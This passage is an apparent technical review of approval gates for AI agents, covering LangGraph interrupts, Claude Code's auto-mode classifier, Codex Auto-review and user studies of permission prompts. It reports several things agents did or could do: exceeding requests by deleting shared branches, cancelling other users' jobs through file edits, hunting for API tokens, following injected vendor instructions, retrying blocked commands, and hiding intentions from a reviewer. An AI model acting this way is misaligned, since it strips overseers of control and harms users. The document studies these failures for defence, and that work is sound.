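3. LangGraph saves the state of the run under an identifier and returns the information to the application, which shows it to a person.
4. When the person answers, the application starts the run again with the same identifier and the answer.
5. LangGraph runs the node again from its first line. When the code reaches `interrupt` this time, the function returns the answer and the node continues.

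Because the node starts again from the top, anything it did before the pause happens a second time. This simplified node for refunding a customer has that fault:

```
record = create_refund_record(order)
answer = interrupt("Refund $120 for this order?")
if answer == "yes":
    pay(record)
```

The node creates a record and pauses. After the approval, it runs again and creates a second record before it pays. The company's books then contain two refunds for one order, even though the approver did everything right. The simplest fix is to move the first line below the question, so that the node does nothing until it has an answer. The developer could also create the record in a separate node, or give it a fixed identifier so that the accounting system ignores duplicates. LangChain's *Durable execution* also suggests wrapping the operation in a "task", because LangGraph stores a task's result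 and reuses it when the node runs again.

Asking two questions in one node creates a less obvious risk, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by position. Suppose a node checks whether a customer's order is still open and, if it is, asks whether to email the customer. It then asks whether to pay a refund. The approver says yes to the email, but the order closes before she says no to the refund. When the node runs again, it skips the email question, so the refund question comes first and receives the "yes" she gave about the email. LangChain warns developers not to skip these calls conditionally, but the framework doesn't enforce the rule.

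OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, always pauses at the same place, just before a tool that needs approval runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that the developer marks which tools need approval. When the model calls one, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns a saved state from which the application can continue. Because the tool's own code hasn't started, the pause can't make it act twice. LangGraph gives the developer more choice about where to pause, which also allows more mistakes.

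The approver receives the names of the agent and the tool, along with the arguments. According to OpenAI's reference documentation, each approval covers one call, unless the application extends it to all later calls of the same tool in that run. Extending it saves the approver time, but after she has approved a $20 refund, a $2,000 refund in the same run would go through without her approval.

### When approval takes hours

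Suppose an agent asks for approval at 5 p.m. on Friday and the manager answers at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the run exists only in a computer's memory, any crash, restart or software update during those 64 hours will destroy it. The agent then has to start over, so it may repeat actions it had already completed, and the model may propose something different from what the manager was asked to approve.

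Saving the state in a database avoids this, and no program has to keep running during the wait. Cloudflare, which offers a similar approval function for agents on its platform, says the wait can last for months. LangGraph saves the state at an interrupt in all three of its durability modes, so the choice of mode matters more for the work before and after the pause. The fastest mode saves only when the run stops, so a crash partway through loses the progress made until then. The strictest mode saves before every new step, which slows the agent down. Even in this mode, if the program crashes after making a payment but before the node finishes, a retry can pay again unless the payment service recognises the duplicate.

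A saved state also describes things as they were on Friday, and by Monday the price may have risen, the item may have sold out, or a colleague may have issued the refund by hand. A credential that expires after an hour, like the tokens Railway now offers, will need renewing. Agents that work through a screen face this problem within seconds. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* points out that windows change on their own and that permission prompts can appear after the agent has formed its plan. Even a short delay between checking the screen and clicking can make the agent act on something it never checked.

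LangChain therefore advises developers to read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before the agent changes anything. The harness should also compare the new values with the ones the approver saw. If she approved a purchase at $120 and the price is now $180, her approval no longer covers it. Asking her again after every small change would be tiresome, and might never end if the price moves constantly. Approving a maximum, such as $130, lets the agent continue within a range she has already considered.

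Someone also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. LangGraph waits indefinitely. For security work, OpenAI recommends treating a timed-out review as a refusal, and Parallax treats unanswered questions the same way. A refusal is the safer default for payments and deletions because the agent can usually ask again later.

### A permitted action that completes a forbidden sequence

An approver who sees the exact action and its current arguments can still miss what it does in combination with earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allowed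 email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break her instruction to share only summary totals.

The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each participant decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The second and third screens each added information to the one before. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it put the user's restriction at the top and stated the combined effect in one sentence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Participants still had to judge whether this was allowed.

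| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, and the effect of organising it better is uncertain. After adjustment for other factors, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

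Moving from the short description to the last screen cuts unsafe approvals by more than half, but it doubles the time per decision and leads people to refuse a few more harmless requests. For 20 approvals, the extra time is five to six minutes. The study doesn't capture approval fatigue, because half of the requests were unsafe, whereas attacks are rare in practice.

### A gate that remembers earlier steps

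Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that can block actions without asking anyone. It records the tool calls the agent makes and ignores the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor records every source that went into it. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. In the tests, it blocked both violations and unknowns.

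The researchers tested two small open models on email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, the same three fields as in the user study. Each model had 120 runs with an attack and 120 without.

| Agent | Gate | Unsafe effects, of 120 attacked runs | Harmless tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
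| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 106 |

The gate stopped nearly 90% of the unsafe effects, but each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks. A check took 24 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the time a person needed. As with CaMeL, the benefit would probably be smaller for stronger models.

The monitor relied mostly on its record of earlier steps. In a separate test with 80 violations that depended on such steps, the full monitor detected 69. It detected 48 without its links between files and their sources, and only 16 without any record of earlier steps. When the researchers removed part of the log, the number detected fell to 51. Companies use many services that log different things, or nothing, so performance there could be closer to that figure.

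### Tying a plan to later actions

Each kind of approval gives the person a different part of the picture.

| What the person approves | What she can judge | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan in English | Missing, unnecessary or unwanted steps | Arguments the agent chooses later; extra actions within a step |
| One action with its arguments | The recipient, the amount, the file name | Where the file's contents came from; steps that the agent left out |
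| One action with its history and the user's restrictions | Whether the sequence leads to a forbidden result | Long chains of earlier steps; anything the log doesn't contain |

Approving the plan is enough when the agent can't do much harm by departing from it and the user can check the result. An example is an agent that collects recipes in a file and whose credentials allow nothing more. If it visits the wrong website or leaves out a recipe, the user can correct the file. Requiring the user to approve each page it opens as well would take time and prevent almost no harm.

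The plan needs an enforced check when a later action is hard to undo and its consequences depend on something the plan doesn't specify. Payments and messages to outsiders are typical cases. The plan also needs a check when the user has restricted how the agent may use data, because the agent can break the restriction through a series of steps that each look acceptable. A check is more important when there is a long wait between the approval and the action.

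For the auditor's report, the check could work like this:

1. The harness turns the plan into limits that software can test: one email, to the auditor's address, before Friday, with an attachment that contains only totals.
2. The user approves these limits together with the plan.
3. The harness stores them where the agent can't change them, as with the list of approved deletions for an inbox, and records the source of each file the agent creates.
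4. Just before the email goes out, a gate compares the actual call with the limits. It lets a matching call through and refuses one that clearly breaks them.
5. If the agent needs a different plan, the old limits apply until the user approves new ones.

The user reads one plan and normally sees no further prompts. Most of the difficulty is in the first step. A file of invoice totals and a file that copies the invoice rows come from the same data, so the gate has to check how the agent produced the attachment as well as where the data came from. Someone has to write rules for this, much as CaMeL's users have to write policies, and a mistake in the rules will affect every run that uses them.

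Some calls will remain unclear because the record is incomplete. When much of the log is missing, blocking them all prevents some harmless tasks from being completed. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83.3% with a full log to 76.7% with a partial one. They suggest sending unclear cases to a person with a statement of what evidence is missing, though they haven't tested this. With a full log, the monitor returned "unknown" in 8 of 240 checks, or about 3%. If a person spent 33 seconds on each unknown, the median time with the best screen, a hundred checks would take the person less than two minutes.

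## Claude Code: approval of each action by a person or a classifier

The simplest gate is a person who approves every tool call. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before it changed a file or ran a command. A classifier now makes most of these decisions. Anthropic has published figures on how well people and the classifier make them, and outside researchers have tested the classifier on harder cases.

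### From prompts to auto mode

Users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026. Many also looked for ways to avoid them:

- An allow rule tells the harness to stop asking about one type of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows every `python` command allows any program written in Python, including one that deletes files.
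- In a sandbox, a command can run without a prompt. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, cite an 84% drop in prompts with Anthropic's sandbox. But users have to configure it for each new capability, and a command that needs the network breaks the isolation.
- Bypass mode switches the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in it.

Auto mode, which sends approval decisions to a classifier, appeared in March as a preview for customers on Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the normal starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

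Claude Code now has six permission modes. The middle column below follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the last column adds the main point where a person can still intervene.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Where the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads only | Before each action |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits, common file commands | After the edits, by reading the changes |
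| Plan | Reads, and exploratory commands that the classifier allows | At the planning stage |
| Auto | Whatever the rules and the classifier allow | When auto mode falls back to prompts, and after the run |
| Don't ask | Only tools on a list | Before the task, by writing the list |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | Before the task, by choosing an isolated machine |

Users can add deny rules, which block a command in every mode, and ask rules, which force a prompt even in auto mode.

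### How auto mode handles a tool call

Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches in a shared code repository. Another tried to change the structure of a production database. Both agents were trying to help but took more initiative than the user wanted. Auto mode mainly targets this kind of overreach, along with honest mistakes about what a command will affect.

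The gate sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. Reads and searches run without a check, and so do calls that match a user's narrow allow rules. While auto mode is on, the harness ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control. Later versions make an exception for some protected files.
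3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and work for other agents.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. The call runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls never reach the second stage, so the slower reasoning adds little to the total computation.

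More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion or sending private data outside the company. The classifier has to judge what an action does, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents. It also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise a repair.

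When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. A false alarm therefore usually results in one retry and takes none of the user's time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

In March, a run without a user present ended at that point. According to the November documentation, the harness still refuses the action, but the agent keeps working and can keep trying variants of a dangerous command. If each variant had an independent 17% chance of getting through (the miss rate Anthropic measured in March), at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 84%. The true figures are probably lower because real variants resemble one another, but stopping the run would remove this risk.

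One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the PocketOS incident. An agent gets an authentication error and searches configuration files for other API tokens, and auto mode is meant to block the search. But the agent's built-in search tools are in the first tier and skip the classifier, so the classifier might not be able to block anything until the agent tries to use a token it has found.

### What the classifier can read

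The classifier in the March version received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic had the harness remove the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, for example by stating that the user approved it earlier. The harness also removed all tool outputs because attackers plant instructions there. A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent if the text looks like a prompt injection.

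Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on real cases of overreach when the inputs included explanations and tool outputs. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. Suppose the agent cancels job abc123, which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the tool call looks the same either way. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, tags each value with its source.

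Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts, which come from the harness rather than the agent. The harness checks whether a repository has unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and whether the destination is public before the agent publishes code. To test the classifier, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by adding context of this kind, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

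The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If she writes "don't push", it blocks the agent from sending code to the shared repository until she lifts the limit. But the classifier reads the limit from the conversation at every check, so compaction can remove the limit, as it probably removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold. Permissions must be more specific than limits. "You can force-push" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's history unless the user also names the branch.

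### Work passed to other agents

Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The subagent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message normally would be, so everything in them looks authorised. The same confusion let an attacker's text take effect in the group of CaMeL agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues built.

Auto mode checks the work at three points:

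1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads its task and can refuse it. At this stage the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for.
2. While the subagent runs, each of its tool calls goes through the same gate as the main agent's.
3. When it finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and the report it wrote. If something looks wrong, the harness puts a security warning at the top of the report.

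When the final check flags a report, the main agent still receives it, along with a warning. A false alarm therefore loses no work, but text from a hijacked subagent also reaches the main agent, which might not act on the warning. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy is stricter because the receiving planner never reads the data.

### The second stage as a tradeoff point

Anthropic tested the classifier in March on three sets of tool calls. The middle column shows the results if the filter's output were final.

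| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Making it stricter reduces misses but increases false alarms, which improves controllability but reduces autonomy and adds latency.

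The second stage also delays the fallback to a person. The prompts return after 20 false alarms, which would take about 235 harmless calls with the filter alone and about 5,000 with both stages.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous calls are and how much damage they do. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, then over a million calls the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about ten more dangerous actions, or one for every 7,800 false alarms it prevents. If each false alarm delays the agent by ten seconds, 7,800 of them take about 22 hours of machine time. That is far too long to spend stopping one bad command in a hobby project, but it could easily be worth it for a company whose production database is at risk. However, some of the blocked calls would have no safer alternative, and the work would stop.

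The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. The 17% figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it sometimes treated a remark such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

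### People and the classifier on the same commands

The classifier has a miss rate of 17%, but the person it replaces also misses dangerous commands. For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the harness replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded each tester's answer, and approving the command had no effect.

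The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may be because testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, and so account for more of the later decisions.

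The results also suggest that a person would add little to the classifier. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Asking the same testers to approve everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have required a prompt for every call. The testers stopped a larger share, about 15%, of the commands the classifier caught, so people and the classifier seem to have trouble with the same commands.

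The 13.6% figure may not be a good general measure of human attention. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that performed better in it. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and people might look more closely at a command that could destroy their own database. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who saw only a short description of each action, refused 45% of unsafe requests, about three times the share in Anthropic's study. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to expect danger.

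The design probably also helped the classifier, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the classifier's known weakness is judging consent in unclear cases. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the same sessions, so the comparison covers blocking dangerous commands but not letting safe ones through.

In ordinary use, users approved 97% of permission prompts by August. That is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% if 99 prompts in 100 were harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. People may engage with plans because they arrive less often and cover more. But many of the rejections may be requests for changes, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted most of the faulty plans they saw.

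Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3 and 7.2 per 10,000 sessions, slightly lower with manual approval. The announcement doesn't give the real flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work.

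### Ambiguous requests

In April, Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on requests that had a clear purpose but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the queue also contains other people's jobs with similar names. For each prompt, a fixed policy determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch.

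The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with simulated commands and took 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model compared each action with the policy. A person checked 50 of that model's judgments and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Clear stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
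| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The overall miss rate combines two problems. One is that the classifier never checks edits to files in the project folder, which made up 93 of the agent's 253 changes (36.8%). All 51 unsafe edits therefore went through. In one traced example, the gate blocked a command to cancel another person's job, but let the agent remove the same job by editing the file that listed it. The agent used the editor when it couldn't find the usual command, and wasn't trying to evade the gate.

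This part of the result depends heavily on the test's design, because a file in the project folder stood in for the cluster or the storage service. In most real projects, deleting a line from a local file doesn't delete anything in the cloud, and version control can restore the line. The gap is real where such files control live systems, for example when a company describes its servers in configuration files and software applies every change automatically.

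The other problem, which is harder to attribute to the simulation, is that the classifier often misjudged the actions it did check. Of those 160 actions, it missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). Two of the tasks closely resemble Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should stop. In one, the user vaguely asks the agent to clean up old branches, and the gate missed 77% of the unsafe actions. In the other, the user asks the agent to cancel "my job", which the agent resolves by picking a job with a similar name, and the gate missed 53%.

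A plausible explanation is that the classifier can't see who owns a job. Ownership appears in the output of the command that lists the jobs, and the harness withholds that output from the classifier. Ji and colleagues conclude that the classifier judges how broad a command looks because it can't verify whether a particular target belongs to the user. It is therefore more likely to flag a batch deletion than a command that names one wrong job. When the request concerned production systems, the classifier blocked more actions overall. False alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, but misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

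The benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so its miss rate doesn't conflict with the 17% from ordinary sessions. The gate had little practical effect in this test. The agent completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks safely with the permission checks off and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks, with one run each. Most of the apparent gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the gate correctly blocked only one unsafe action, so chance may account for much of it.

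Anthropic has changed both the rules and the underlying model since April, so current results could be better. Outsiders can't easily check because, as *SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released an open benchmark for its gate.

### Commands that do more than the user asked

The classifier can also fail when the request is explicit. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a program called `tool`. Auto mode allows the agent to run it, but the program also overwrites one of the project's source files. In another case, the command for updating a database also drops three tables. A person who read only the commands would probably approve them too.

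That study's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the approver a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the approving model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update it needed. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second for each allowed command. The method needs a realistic copy of whatever the command affects, which is much easier to provide for a project folder than for a hosting company's servers.

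In a test in *Ajar* (2026), auto mode's classifier allowed every tool call when the instruction for it was in the user's own message. This is reasonable if the classifier is meant to stop an agent from exceeding its orders, but it gives little protection against a user who orders the wrong thing. However, Anthropic's August announcement describes actions that the classifier should refuse even on request, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

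### Codex: review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review* describes it as a change of reviewer, not a grant of permission. Codex works inside a sandbox and can do anything the sandbox permits without review. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, such as use the network or write to another folder, a second agent decides in place of the user.

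| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most calls other than reads and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What it reads | User's messages, tool calls, the project's standing instructions | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their outputs |
| What stops the agent after repeated denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session; prompts return | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews; the turn ends |
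| How a user overrides a denial | Names the exact action, or approves it from a list | Approves one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and manual approval would have prompted the user for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

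The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real cases, because each company chose its own examples. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary or do damage inside the sandbox.

Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs, while auto mode's classifier does not. The reviewer can therefore use a list of jobs to check who owns each one, information that auto mode lacked in AmPermBench. But an attacker's text in a tool output can also reach the reviewer. An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is consistent with this concern but does not prove it. In 720 attempts at prompt injection, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode.

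Most of that difference comes from the agents. With no gate, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time against the Claude models. Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Codex's sandbox is a firmer boundary than a classifier because the operating system enforces it regardless of the model's output. The sandbox doesn't remove the problem with file edits, since edits inside the permitted folder also run without review. Claude Code users can combine auto mode with a sandbox, and Willison (2026) considers a sandbox the only safe arrangement for agents that might attract an attacker.

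### Actions that people still review themselves

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March, it described auto mode as an improvement for people who skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every approval prompt carefully.

Some Anthropic customers already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, leaves auto mode when a session involves live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic selected these customer accounts, so they show how people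 can use the two modes together but not how many do.

An ask rule can make the switch automatic. A team could let the classifier handle ordinary commands and require a prompt for every command that changes production. If an agent makes 300 tool calls a day and two of them change production, the user gets two prompts and has time to spend a minute reading each one. Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough, since the testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt should also show what the command will affect, which made a large difference to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers.

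Ask rules match a command as the agent writes it. A rule for the command that deploys a website won't match a script that does the same thing under another name, so the classifier decides whether to allow the script. For production systems, a credential that can't make changes without a second person's approval is more dependable, because the service enforces that requirement however the agent writes the command.

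## Experiments on how often an agent should ask

A team that requires approval for every production command still has to decide how often someone should stop the agent and check the rest of its work. The agent may take hundreds of ordinary steps between approvals, and mistakes in those steps waste time even when they do no lasting damage.

### A formula for the check interval

Suppose that a check takes a person c seconds, that each step takes the agent s seconds, and that each step has a small chance p of going wrong. The person checks after every k steps, so checking adds c/k seconds per step. An interval of k steps contains about pk errors. An error falls halfway through the interval on average, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps, which takes ks/2 seconds. Spread over the whole interval, the rework adds pks/2 seconds per step. The total cost per step is

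c/k + pks/2.

Rarer checks make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

k = √(2c/(ps)).

With a 30-second check and 10-second steps that each have a 2% chance of error, the best interval is about 17 steps, and checks and rework together take about 3.5 seconds per step. Checking after every step would take about 30 seconds per step, and checking after every 100 steps about 10. The interval doesn't need to be exact, because halving or doubling the best one adds only 25% to the time spent on checks and rework. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so an agent with a quarter of the errors still needs half as many checks.

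The formula assumes that each check finds every error and that the agent can undo the damage by redoing the steps. It therefore doesn't apply to irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A person has to check those beforehand. If a mistake would cost L seconds of someone's time and the person has a chance d of catching it, the check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

With the same 2% error rate and 30-second check, it is worth asking a perfect reviewer about any action where a mistake would waste more than 25 minutes.

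### Checks along the way or only at the end

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) began by studying how people find an agent's mistakes. Eight participants each supervised commercial agents through five tasks, from planning a trip to editing an image. They usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first bad one, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to look.

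The researchers built a model with a separate time for each part of this routine and a separate chance of error for each step. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time.

They then tested the schedules with 48 people from a university community, most of whom used language models weekly or daily. The agent was simulated with fixed timing, and the researchers planted errors they had seen real agents make. Each participant did three kinds of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end, plus one run without an error.

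| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by earlier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 47.6 s (17.4%) |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 17.4 s (7.5%) |
| Playing Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 49.0 s (15.6%) |

On average, a run took 229 seconds with the extra checks and 265 seconds without them, a saving of 13.5%. Almost all of the saving came from runs with errors near the start. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This also supports letting the user correct the plan before the agent starts, as Magentic-UI does.

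Participants preferred the extra checks by 39 to 7, with two undecided, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. They wanted fewer checks for tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, although the agent's error rate per step was highest there.

The simple formula gives similar results for these tasks. If a check takes 30 seconds, the best interval is about five steps for the eight-step shopping task, eight for the 12-step editing task and nine for the 16-step game. But the assumed error rates are high for current agents. If the game agent made an error in 0.5% of its steps, the best interval would be about 35 steps, more than twice the length of the task, and a single check at the end would be enough. The saving of 13.5% therefore applies to short tasks with an unreliable agent. The study also didn't test how people did with a check after every step or at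 some other fixed interval, so it doesn't show how much the model's placement of the checks contributed.

The study casts doubt on two of the formula's assumptions. In five of the 40 trials with commercial agents, participants failed to identify an error. The time for a check also depends on how much there is to read, and the average check took 38% less time when people checked more often. A more realistic formula would divide the time for a check into a fixed part, for switching attention to the task, and a part that grows with the number of steps. Only the fixed part affects the best interval, because the person reads each step once however often she checks.

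Participants were also sitting in front of the screen. A user who is doing something else may take ten minutes to notice a question while the agent waits. If the goal is to finish the job soon, c, the time per check, should include that wait. In the first example, this raises c from 30 to 630 seconds and the best interval between checks from 17 steps to about 79.

### Standing rules that put off the decision

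Some actions are unwanted even when the agent carries them out correctly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways to control such actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

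One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, ran eight and referred the other ten to the participant. Each participant in the third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

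| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules removed about seven prompts per person but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time they saved relative to approval of each action could also be due to chance, since the interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

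Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the same person to decide later, when the agent makes a specific request that often looks reasonable. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. In 56 of the 199 prompts, the participant had said before the session that the agent should never take that action, but participants still approved 24 of the 56.

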